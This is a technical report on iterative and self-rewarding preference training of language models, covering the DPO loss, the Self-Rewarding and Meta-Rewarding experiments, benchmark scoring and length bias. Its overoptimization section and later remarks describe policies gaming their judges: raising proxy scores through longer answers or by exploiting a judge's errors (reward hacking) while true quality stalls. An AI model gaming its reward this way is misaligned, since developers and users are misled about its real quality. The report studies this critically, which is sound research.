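# Gains and plateaus in iterative, online and self-rewarding preference optimization

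## How iterative preference training works and how its results are scored

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model in rounds on comparisons between its own answers. In each round, the model answers a set of prompts, a judge ranks the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then answers more prompts in the next round. The judge may be a group of people, a separate scoring model, a larger language model, a program that checks answers, or the model being trained.

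Iterative preference training is part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's long first training on general text. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Unlike sample answers, comparisons between answers also show the model what to avoid, and people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one. One pass over a set of comparisons is now routine. It is less clear how much a second, third or fourth pass adds, and when further passes stop helping or start to hurt. Much of the central evidence comes from 2024 and from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

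In this report, "policy" means the language model being trained, and "seed model" means the model that the first round starts from.

### From a ranking to a training signal

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The common method is to sample several answers to a prompt, score them, and keep the best and the worst. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) sampled four answers per prompt, had the model grade each answer three times on a five-point scale, averaged the grades, and dropped the pair if both answers had the same score.

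The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which scores answers as a proxy for human preference. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen reference model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution over outputs differs from the reference model's.

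Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. Their argument starts from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize the reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. The policy that solves it exactly has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big/\,Z(x)$$

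Here $Z(x)$ is a normalizing sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy, as $r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big)$. The standard statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the pairs, the DPO loss:

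$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winning" and "losing").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.
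- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity for the frozen reference model.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how tightly the loss ties the policy to the reference. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.

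The difference of logarithms in the right-hand formula is the answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the reference's. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives $\hat r(y)$, the answer's implicit reward. Anyone with access to both sets of probabilities can therefore use a DPO-trained policy to score answers.

For example, suppose $\beta=0.1$ and, after some training, the log-ratio is $+2$ for the chosen answer and $-1$ for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to produce the chosen answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.574\approx 0.55$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, both log-ratios are zero and the loss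 is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.3, the loss would be about 0.85.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that is larger the more the implicit reward favors $y_l$ over $y_w$. In the example the weight is 0.43, compared with 0.5 at the start and 0.57 for the wrongly ordered pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

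The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the chosen answer has become less likely. The judge's scores do not enter the loss once the pair is formed, so a pair graded 5 against 1 trains the policy in the same way as a pair graded 4.3 against 4.0. An accidental ranking of two near-identical answers therefore affects the loss as much as a ranking made for a clear reason.

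### One round, and the one after it

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, set out the whole cycle as an algorithm. A round in their scheme runs like this:

1. The current policy writes new prompts, modelled on a starting pool.
2. The same policy samples several candidate answers to each prompt.
3. A separate reward model ranks the candidates, and the top and bottom answers become the preference pair.
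4. Training on the pairs, with DPO or a variant of it, produces a new policy. The policy from the start of the round serves as the reference.

By default, they trained on 20,000 pairs per round, in one pass with batches of 256, so each round made fewer than 80 weight updates.

The second round repeats the same steps, but the updated policy now generates the answers, so the pairs show its current mistakes rather than the seed model's. The updated policy also becomes the new reference. The chosen answer that the first round made 7.4 times more likely therefore starts again at a ratio of 1, and the loss on new pairs starts again at 0.69. As a result, the KL term limits how far the policy moves within a round, but nothing in the loss limits how far it moves from the seed model across all rounds.

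The reason to sample fresh answers is that a fixed dataset ranks answers written by other models, or by the policy before training changed it. Such comparisons may provide little information about the answers the policy would write now. Shen and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in a single round of DPO. When they kept the dataset's own answers but replaced GPT-4's rankings with those of a reward model, the length-adjusted win rate on one chat benchmark rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%. When they had the policy write the answers itself, it rose to 23.7%. The average answer also grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and answer length complicates almost every result of this kind.

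### Where the studies differ

Studies of iterative preference optimization differ most in what ranks the answers. A frozen reward model takes little compute and is consistent, but the policy can exploit the same errors in every round. Yuan and colleagues objected that a frozen judge cannot improve with the policy, so it may become the bottleneck. They had the policy rank its own answers, an arrangement known as self-rewarding, through LLM-as-a-judge prompting, in which a language model is instructed to grade or compare answers. Shen and colleagues tried a language model as judge and found that it gave worse results than an existing reward model and cost more. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey since revised to include work from 2025, describes this as a stronger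 signal than any judgement of taste.

Studies also vary in how often they sample new answers. Offline DPO uses one fixed dataset, iterative DPO samples a new batch at the start of each round, and online DPO samples and ranks answers continually during training. In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify iterative DPO as "on-policy", meaning it learns from answers by the current or a recent policy, and ordinary DPO as offline. Shen and colleagues held the total number of pairs constant and got higher scores and steadier training from more rounds with fewer pairs in each, though the benefit became marginal below a certain batch size.

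The choice of reference model gets less attention than it should. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model, reasoning that a reward estimate is accurate only near the answers it was fitted on. Shen and colleagues updated the reference each round, which loosens the constraint to stay near the SFT model. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compares the losses of about a dozen DPO variants and finds that several (CPO, ORPO and SimPO) use no reference model, while its own loss mixes the SFT model with a constant margin. Even well-known experiments do not always specify the reference. Yuan and colleagues state that each model starts from the previous model's weights, but their main text does not name the reference model in the DPO loss.

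### From a fixed dataset to iterative DPO

DPO began as an offline method. The original paper tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, using preference data collected in advance, and presented the lack of sampling during training as one of its advantages. Within a year, *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reintroduced sampling. That paper was mainly about a different loss, the pairwise cringe loss, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and pushes the probability of each token in the rejected answer below that of a plausible alternative. The loss stops applying once the chosen answer is much more probable than the rejected one. Xu, Lee and colleagues trained with this loss in two steps, applied the same two steps to DPO for comparison, and called the result Iterative DPO.

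In the experiment, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 demonstrations to produce the SFT model, then trained it on 10,000 human preference pairs. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, and a fixed reward model scored them. The team added the best and worst answers to the human pairs and used the combined data for a second run, which also started from the SFT model. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares answers with those of OpenAI's older Davinci-003, the SFT model won 36.7% of the time, DPO 50.2% and Iterative DPO 53.6%. With the pairwise cringe loss, the win rate rose from 52.0% after the first run to 54.7% after the second.

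The second step raised DPO's score by 3.4 points, compared with 13.5 for the first. The 3.4 points cannot all be attributed to fresh sampling, because the second run also used 20,000 additional prompts, and Xu and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

### Counting rounds

Iteration counts are not directly comparable across these studies because "iteration 1" refers to different steps. Xu and colleagues use it for DPO on a ready-made human dataset. Yuan and colleagues use it for supervised fine-tuning, so their "three iterations" include only two rounds of DPO. For Shen and colleagues, the first iteration is already a full cycle.

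| Work | Authors' label | Training in that step | Preference rounds completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Iteration 1 | DPO on existing human pairs | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Iteration 2 | DPO on human pairs plus newly ranked answers | 1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Iteration 1 ($M_1$) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Iteration 2 ($M_2$) | DPO on answers by $M_1$ | 1 |
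| Yuan and colleagues | Iteration 3 ($M_3$) | DPO on answers by $M_2$ | 2 |
| Shen and colleagues | First iteration | DPO-type training on the base model's answers | 1 |

From here on, this report counts iterations in preference rounds. A preference round is one cycle of sampling answers, ranking them and training on the ranking, so supervised fine-tuning does not count. A claim that gains continue "through iteration three" rests on three observed gains under this convention, but only two if supervised fine-tuning is counted as the first iteration.

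### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Most of these studies report their gains on three chat benchmarks, each of which uses a language model as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matched GPT-4 Turbo would score 50%. Answer length strongly affects this rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo itself, changing only the instruction about detail, and found a win rate of 22.9% with concise answers requested and 64.3% with detailed ones. The paper's length-controlled (LC) win rate uses a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long.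 The LC win rates for the same two instructions were 41.9% and 51.6%. Raw and LC figures are not interchangeable. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers are fairly short, had a raw win rate of 29.0% and an LC win rate of 40.4%.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by automatically selecting 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 queries to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A judge model, usually GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with that of an early GPT-4 from March 2023, and it judges each pair in both orders. The score is again a win rate, but it cannot be compared with an AlpacaEval win rate because the opponent is different and the prompts are harder.

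MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, which cover eight categories and each have a follow-up. GPT-4 usually grades the answers out of ten without comparing them to another model's. The paper also provided the main justification for using an LLM as a judge, which is that GPT-4 agreed with human voters in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the voters agreed with one another.

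A benchmark that tracks rounds of training has to tell similar models apart, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval do this much better than MT-Bench. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and found that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and 22.6% on MT-Bench. They designed Arena-Hard themselves, but the gap between MT-Bench and the other two is too large to dismiss for that reason. Successive versions of one policy are also harder to tell apart than these 20 models, because they tend to be much more alike than models from different developers.

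Treating AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons as independent wins and losses gives a 20% win rate a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points, so a round that appears to add one point may have added nothing. A plateau is therefore a round with no gain beyond measurement error, and degradation is a round that makes the result worse.

A large gain does not by itself show that repeated training rounds caused it. Zhao and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate from 22.92% to 51.66% with an improved loss and an offline dataset, without sampling any new answers during training. To show that repetition helps, a multi-round method should beat a well-tuned single round, but many studies compare it only with the seed model.

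### Overoptimization

Every judge in the training loop only approximates what the developers want. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score that researchers treat as the truth. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for the regime where increasing the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

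Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by replacing human judges with a model. A reward model of 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth and labelled 100,000 comparisons. On most of these they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a policy against the proxies. The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fit the gold score:

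$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. This $\beta$ is not the one in the DPO loss. In the left-hand formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the right-hand formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies and more comparison data raised the gold score. In this setup, a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. These results are for a single frozen proxy, not for one that researchers retrain between rounds.

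DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described DPO-type methods. Adding a length correction to the training loss did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

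In that study the falling win rate revealed the damage, but a rising win rate is much weaker evidence of real improvement. The benchmark judge is also a proxy, and it can share biases with the judge used in training. If both favour long answers, a policy that learns to write longer ones will score higher with both, whether or not people would find the answers better. In the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, a one-line request for detail raised the raw win rate from 50% to 64.3% without any training. The LC win rate corrects for length but not for other features that both judges may reward, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. Yuan and colleagues raised this problem about their own results, in which one language model supplied the training reward and another did much of the final evaluation. To separate real improvement from overoptimization, researchers need a measure that does not share the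 training judge's errors, such as blind human votes or tasks with answers that a program can verify.

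## Self-Rewarding Language Models: Llama 2 70B judging its own answers

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published the best-known experiment with a model that ranks its own answers. They taught Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 both to answer prompts and to grade answers, then ran two rounds of DPO using its own grades. They wanted a judge that could keep improving, because a frozen judge limits training and a reward model fitted to human preferences may never judge better than the people it learned from. They argued that if the same model writes and grades, training it to follow instructions better may also make it a better grader, and better grades would improve the training data for the next round.

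The paper therefore claims that both the model's answers and its judging improve from round to round. The evidence that the answers improve is good, with a large reservation about their length, but the evidence that the judging improves is thin.

### Seed data and the grading prompt

The base version of Llama 2 70B only continues text, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning on two small datasets. Both came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The first dataset contained 3,200 English prompts, each with a top-ranked human answer.

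The second dataset was used to train the model to grade answers. Open Assistant includes rankings of several human answers to the same prompt, but no scores or reasons. The team trained a model on the 3,200 instruction examples alone (the SFT baseline) and had it grade the ranked answers, with a written justification for each grade. They kept the gradings whose order agreed with the human ranking. The model gave so many answers a 4 that they also discarded some of those gradings. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

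The grading prompt uses an additive scale with a maximum of five points. An answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well-organized, comprehensive and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being expert and engaging, with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.

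The wording of this prompt mattered a lot. Yuan and colleagues also tried an older prompt that describes five levels of quality and asks the model to pick one. With that prompt, the SFT baseline ordered only 26.6% of answer pairs the same way as the human rankings, compared with 65.1% with the additive prompt, and its rank correlation with the human order was slightly negative (−0.18). They think the additive prompt works better because it breaks one hard judgement into several easier ones.

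Fine-tuning on both datasets produced a model called M1. Learning to grade did not make its answers worse. With GPT-4 as the judge, M1 won 30.5% of comparisons with the SFT baseline, lost 30.9%, and tied the rest.

The judging examples also helped the loop produce enough preference pairs. The team trained a parallel series of models without them, and those models often failed to give a score in the required format. When they did, the score was usually a 4. Equal scores produce no preference pair, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The models still improved on the SFT baseline but did much worse than the main series. This comparison can't separate the effect of worse grades from the effect of having so few pairs.

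### How the model made its own training pairs

M1 wrote four answers per prompt and graded each answer three times, and the three grades were averaged. This produced 3,964 preference pairs, and DPO on those pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then produced 6,942 pairs, which the team used to train M3.

The second dataset is larger because it came from more prompts. According to the July 2024 conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues used 5,000 generated prompts in the first round and 15,000 in the second. If each prompt gave at most one pair, about 79% of prompts produced a usable pair in the first round and 46% in the second. Yuan and colleagues do not discuss the drop. M2 may have given tied grades more often than M1 did, which would mean the judge was already distinguishing between fewer answers after one round.

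A published example shows how small those differences could be. The prompt is a request for tips on taking better photographs with a smartphone. Both answers list the same eight tips, with two in a different order and some changes of wording. Only the winning answer has a closing paragraph of general encouragement.

The contrast between good and bad answers seems to have been necessary. As an alternative, the team added 11,254 answers that the model had graded 5 out of 5 to the supervised fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. The team could not find a configuration in which imitating the best answers helped.

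### Gains over two rounds, and a smaller third

The first version of the paper stops at M3. The conference version adds one more round, which produces M4, and reports only an AlpacaEval 2 result for that model.

| Model | Preference rounds completed | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (raw) | MT-Bench score | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 9.94% | 6.78 | 1,092 | 78.7% |
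| M2 | 1 | 15.38% | 7.01 | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 2 | 20.44% | 7.25 | 2,552 | 81.7% |
| M4 | 3 | 22.97% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

On AlpacaEval 2, the three preference rounds added 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points. If the 805 comparisons are treated as independent wins and losses, these gains are about 3.3, 2.7 and 1.2 times their standard errors. A paired analysis could be more sensitive because the models answered the same prompts, but on the published figures the third round may already be a plateau. Yuan and colleagues read the trend similarly and expect the gains to stop. The second round also gained slightly less than the first despite having 75% more pairs.

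M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). This chat leaderboard ranking drew much of the attention to the paper, but it does not mean that M3 matched those models in general ability. On the mathematics questions in MT-Bench, M3 scored 3.5 out of 10.

The team also compared the models directly on 256 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

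| Comparison | First model wins | Ties | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 against M1 | 55.5% | 32.8% | 11.7% |
| M3 against M2 | 47.7% | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| M2 against SFT baseline | 49.2% | 36.3% | 14.5% |
| M3 against SFT baseline | 62.5% | 27.7% | 9.8% |

These margins are far too large to be sampling error. GPT-4 clearly preferred each model's answers to the previous model's, at least through M3, but it is less clear which features of the answers led to this preference.

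A human evaluation gives partial support. The team drew 50 of the 256 prompts at random and compared each model's answers with those of the SFT baseline. Three annotators judged each pair blind, and the majority decided. M3 won on 33 prompts and lost on 9, M2 won on 28 and lost on 10, and M1 won on 14 and lost on 23. The annotators thus preferred both DPO-trained models, M2 and M3, to the baseline. The human evidence for the second round is weak, because M3 won on only five more prompts than M2 and the annotators never compared the two directly. The annotators were also the paper's authors. The judging was blind, but they could see how long the answers were, and on AlpacaEval M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's.

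### Longer answers and lower test scores

The average answer became 42% longer in the first round and another 64% longer in the second. The paper reports no length-controlled win rate, so its headline results don't separate the effect of better answers from that of longer ones, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a factor. The second round added more than twice as many characters as the first but raised the win rate slightly less, so the win rate did not simply follow length, but this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from length.

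The grading prompt may have encouraged the growth in length. Its fourth point is for a comprehensive answer, and its fifth requires that nothing be extraneous. But it has no instruction to disregard length, unlike one of the judging prompts in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). Some evidence also suggests that self-rewarding can work without the extra length. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a version with length control raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's LC win rate from 22.9% to 35.5%.

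Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly fell. Between M1 and M3, accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. The largest drop was on ARC-Easy, from 78.1% to 72.4%. Scores on seven of the nine tests fell in both rounds. The exceptions were MMLU, a broad knowledge test where the score stayed at about 69.3%, and OpenBookQA, where it rose by less than a point.

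Yuan and colleagues describe these results as roughly similar to the baselines. That is fair for some results, since M3 still scored higher on GSM8K than the SFT baseline (50.7%) and slightly higher than the original Llama 2 (56.8%). They add that the training prompts had little to do with the skills tested, and that similar losses occurred in earlier work on RLHF. They also note that several tests score the model by which multiple-choice option it assigns the highest probability, which differs from what the training rewards. That explanation applies to ARC-Challenge but not to GSM8K or Natural Questions, which require the model to write an answer. Any one of the smaller declines could be noise, but seven declines in each of two successive rounds look more like a modest decline caused by the training.

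Mathematics and reasoning scores also improved little on the chat benchmarks. The combined MT-Bench score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. In reasoning alone, M3 scored 4.80, below the SFT baseline's 5.30, although each MT-Bench category has only ten questions. The win rate on AlpacaEval's 52 mathematics and logic prompts did not improve. The team concluded that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. This fits the method, because a model that cannot solve a problem has little basis for choosing between two solutions to it.

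### Whether the judge improved

The team tested the judge on held-out Open Assistant answers, counting how often the model ordered two answers as the human ranking did. The SFT baseline agreed with the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs and M1 on 78.7%. This gain of 13.6 points came from the 1,630 judging examples, which the team had filtered with human rankings. Self-training then added 1.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, so human-derived data accounts for more than four-fifths of the total improvement.

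The later gains are small enough that the size of the test matters. The test had 541 examples, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. If each example is one graded answer, as the data description suggests, the test covered about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs of answers. With 500 independent pairs, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 13.6-point gain is nearly five times its standard error. The two later gains are each smaller than one standard error, and their sum, 3.0 points, is only slightly larger than one. If the 541 examples were prompts instead, there would be about 1,400 pairs, and the combined later gain would be roughly two standard errors.

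This calculation is rough in both directions. Pairs from the same prompt share answers, so they are not fully independent and the true error is larger. But all the models graded the same answers, so a paired test would be more sensitive. On 500 pairs, M3 would have ordered only about 15 more correctly than M1, after subtracting the pairs on which it did worse. That net gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 60 pairs. The paper does not report how often they disagreed.

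The other measures of the judge all come from the same gradings, so they don't settle the question. The rank correlation with human judgements rose from 0.279 for M1 to 0.331 for M2 and 0.349 for M3. M1 reproduced the full human ranking on 13.1% of prompts, and M2 and M3 each did so on 14.3%. Among answers given a perfect 5, the share that people had also ranked highest rose from 41.5% for M1 to 44.3% for M2, then fell to 43.2% for M3.

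The test is also easier than the judge's real task in one respect. Different people wrote its answers, while in training the judge has to rank four answers from a single model, and these may be as alike as the two lists of photography tips. The 81.7% agreement rate on the test therefore does not measure how often the model ranked its own answers correctly.

The results show that the model kept its ability to grade through two rounds of training on data that contained almost no grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading held up and improved because it is a form of instruction following. But they did not keep M1 as the judge in the second round and compare the result with M3, which would have shown whether an improving judge matters. Without that comparison, one cannot attribute M3's gain to better grades, because it could have come just as well from fresh answers and more pairs.

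The starting quality of the judge probably matters more. *IPO* (2025) compared the same kind of five-point self-grading with another way of getting preferences from a model. Self-grading did very poorly on base models and trailed the alternative by the widest margin on small ones, which may help explain why later studies had trouble with the method at 7 billion parameters.

### Help from other models

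The model being trained wrote and graded all the answers, but two other models also took part. The first was Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's assistant version of Llama 2, which generated each new prompt from eight examples, six from the seed data and two that it had generated earlier. The team then filtered out near-duplicates and unsuitable prompts. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat on more than a million human annotations, so the prompts also drew on human data beyond the small seed dataset.

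The models could probably have done without this help. The team used a fixed pool of prompts to save time, and in a small check M1, M2 and M3 all wrote usable new prompts in 30 out of 30 cases. M2 and M3 also tended to answer the prompts, so their output would have needed some cleanup. Nobody trained a model on those prompts.

Anthropic's Claude 2 had a more consequential role, because the team used its comparisons to decide when to stop DPO training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 updates, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. At 16 pairs per update, one pass over the first dataset takes only about 250 updates, so this decision could have a large effect on how long each round of training lasted.

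These comparisons, in the same format as AlpacaEval's, gave the team an outside check against overoptimization, so the results do not show that a self-rewarding model can detect on its own when training should stop. The results may also slightly overstate the method's gains, because the team selected checkpoints that one language model preferred and then evaluated them largely with another.

### The authors' caveats and later runs

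Yuan and colleagues called their findings preliminary. They tested one model family at one size with one seed dataset, and they wanted to see how the effect changes with more rounds and with stronger or weaker models. They did not examine whether the policy learned to exploit its own grading (reward hacking), and they ran no safety evaluation. Even before running the third preference round, they expected the improvement to saturate in realistic use.

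No rerun or longer version of the 70B experiment on general instructions has turned up in the 2025 and 2026 literature, although a paper on another subject could include one as a baseline. The closest match in size is on mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the original method as a baseline for their variant, which grades individual reasoning steps. Their larger model was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialized for mathematics. They scored it by accuracy on six benchmarks, so the evaluation did not depend on a language model's judgment.

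With the original method, average accuracy was 57.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8% after one, two and three preference rounds. Most of this change came from two very small tests. In the last round, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 42.5% on AMC 2023, a difference of four problems out of 40, and from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of two out of 30. Without these tests, the four averages are 69.6%, 69.3%, 69.6% and 69.8%. On this evidence, three rounds of self-rewarding neither helped nor harmed a strong mathematics model. This agrees with the lack of progress on mathematics in the Llama 2 experiment, but it doesn't show what a longer run on general instructions would do.

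*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate judge model, in versions with 6 and 13 billion parameters, and concluded that self-judgement may have no advantage when a stronger reward model is available. This bears on the original argument that a separate judge is a bottleneck. If so, the remaining reasons to use self-rewarding are convenience or the lack of a better judge.

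There is also now a theory of the general idea, in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), but it analyses a different reward. The model does not read its answers and grade them. Its reward for an answer is the log-probability that it already assigns to it, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$ and also the reference. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

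$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely after one round and sixteen times as likely after two. This training therefore concentrates the policy on answers that were already likely. In the 70B experiment, however, Llama 2 could give a high written grade to an answer it rarely produced, so guarantees for the log-probability reward do not carry over.

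## Meta-Rewarding: four rounds in which the judge is trained too

In the 70B experiment, the model learned to grade from human-ranked examples before the first preference round and had almost no further training in grading after that. Tianhao Wu and colleagues at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, including several of the original team, suspected that this limited self-rewarding. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), they argued that if the policy improves while the judge does not, training soon saturates, or the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. They therefore had the model grade its own grading and trained it on the results.

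Meta-Rewarding raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4% in four rounds. An ordinary self-rewarding run ended at 35.5%. The gain is large, but the evidence that a better judge produced it is weak.

### Actor, judge and meta-judge

One model fills three roles. As the actor, it writes answers. As the judge, it scores each answer out of five, using the same additive grading prompt as in the 70B experiment. As the meta-judge, it compares two of the judge's written judgments of the same answer, given the prompt, the answer and the grading rubric, and picks the one that applies the rubric more accurately. DPO then trains the model on pairs of answers ranked by the judge's scores and pairs of judgments ranked by the meta-judge's decisions.

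Wu and colleagues wanted to train the judge where it was least certain. It had scored every answer eleven times, so for each prompt they chose the answer whose scores had the highest variance. The meta-judge then compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, taking each pair in both orders. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so a single prompt could require 110 comparisons.

Language models often favor an option because of where it appears, and the team corrected for this with weights. If the judgment in first position won 60% of all decisions, for example, a win from first position would count as 0.4 and a win from second position as 0.6. The weighted wins of judgment $m$ over judgment $n$ add up to a number $B_{mn}$. The team then gave each judgment an Elo score $\varepsilon$, similar to a chess rating, by solving

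$$\max_{\varepsilon}\;\sum_{m,n}B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to judgments instead of answers. The judgment with the highest Elo score became the chosen one and the lowest became the rejected one. The meta-judge also tended to prefer long judgments, so the team discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second.

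### A rule that favors short answers

The judge had a similar weakness for long answers, which had more than doubled in length in the 70B experiment. To counter this, Wu and colleagues stopped automatically choosing the top-scoring answer. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores among the answers to a prompt. The chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least

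$$S_{\max}-\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $S_{\min}+\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$. The constant $\rho$ sets how wide the two tiers are. With $\rho=0$, only the score matters.

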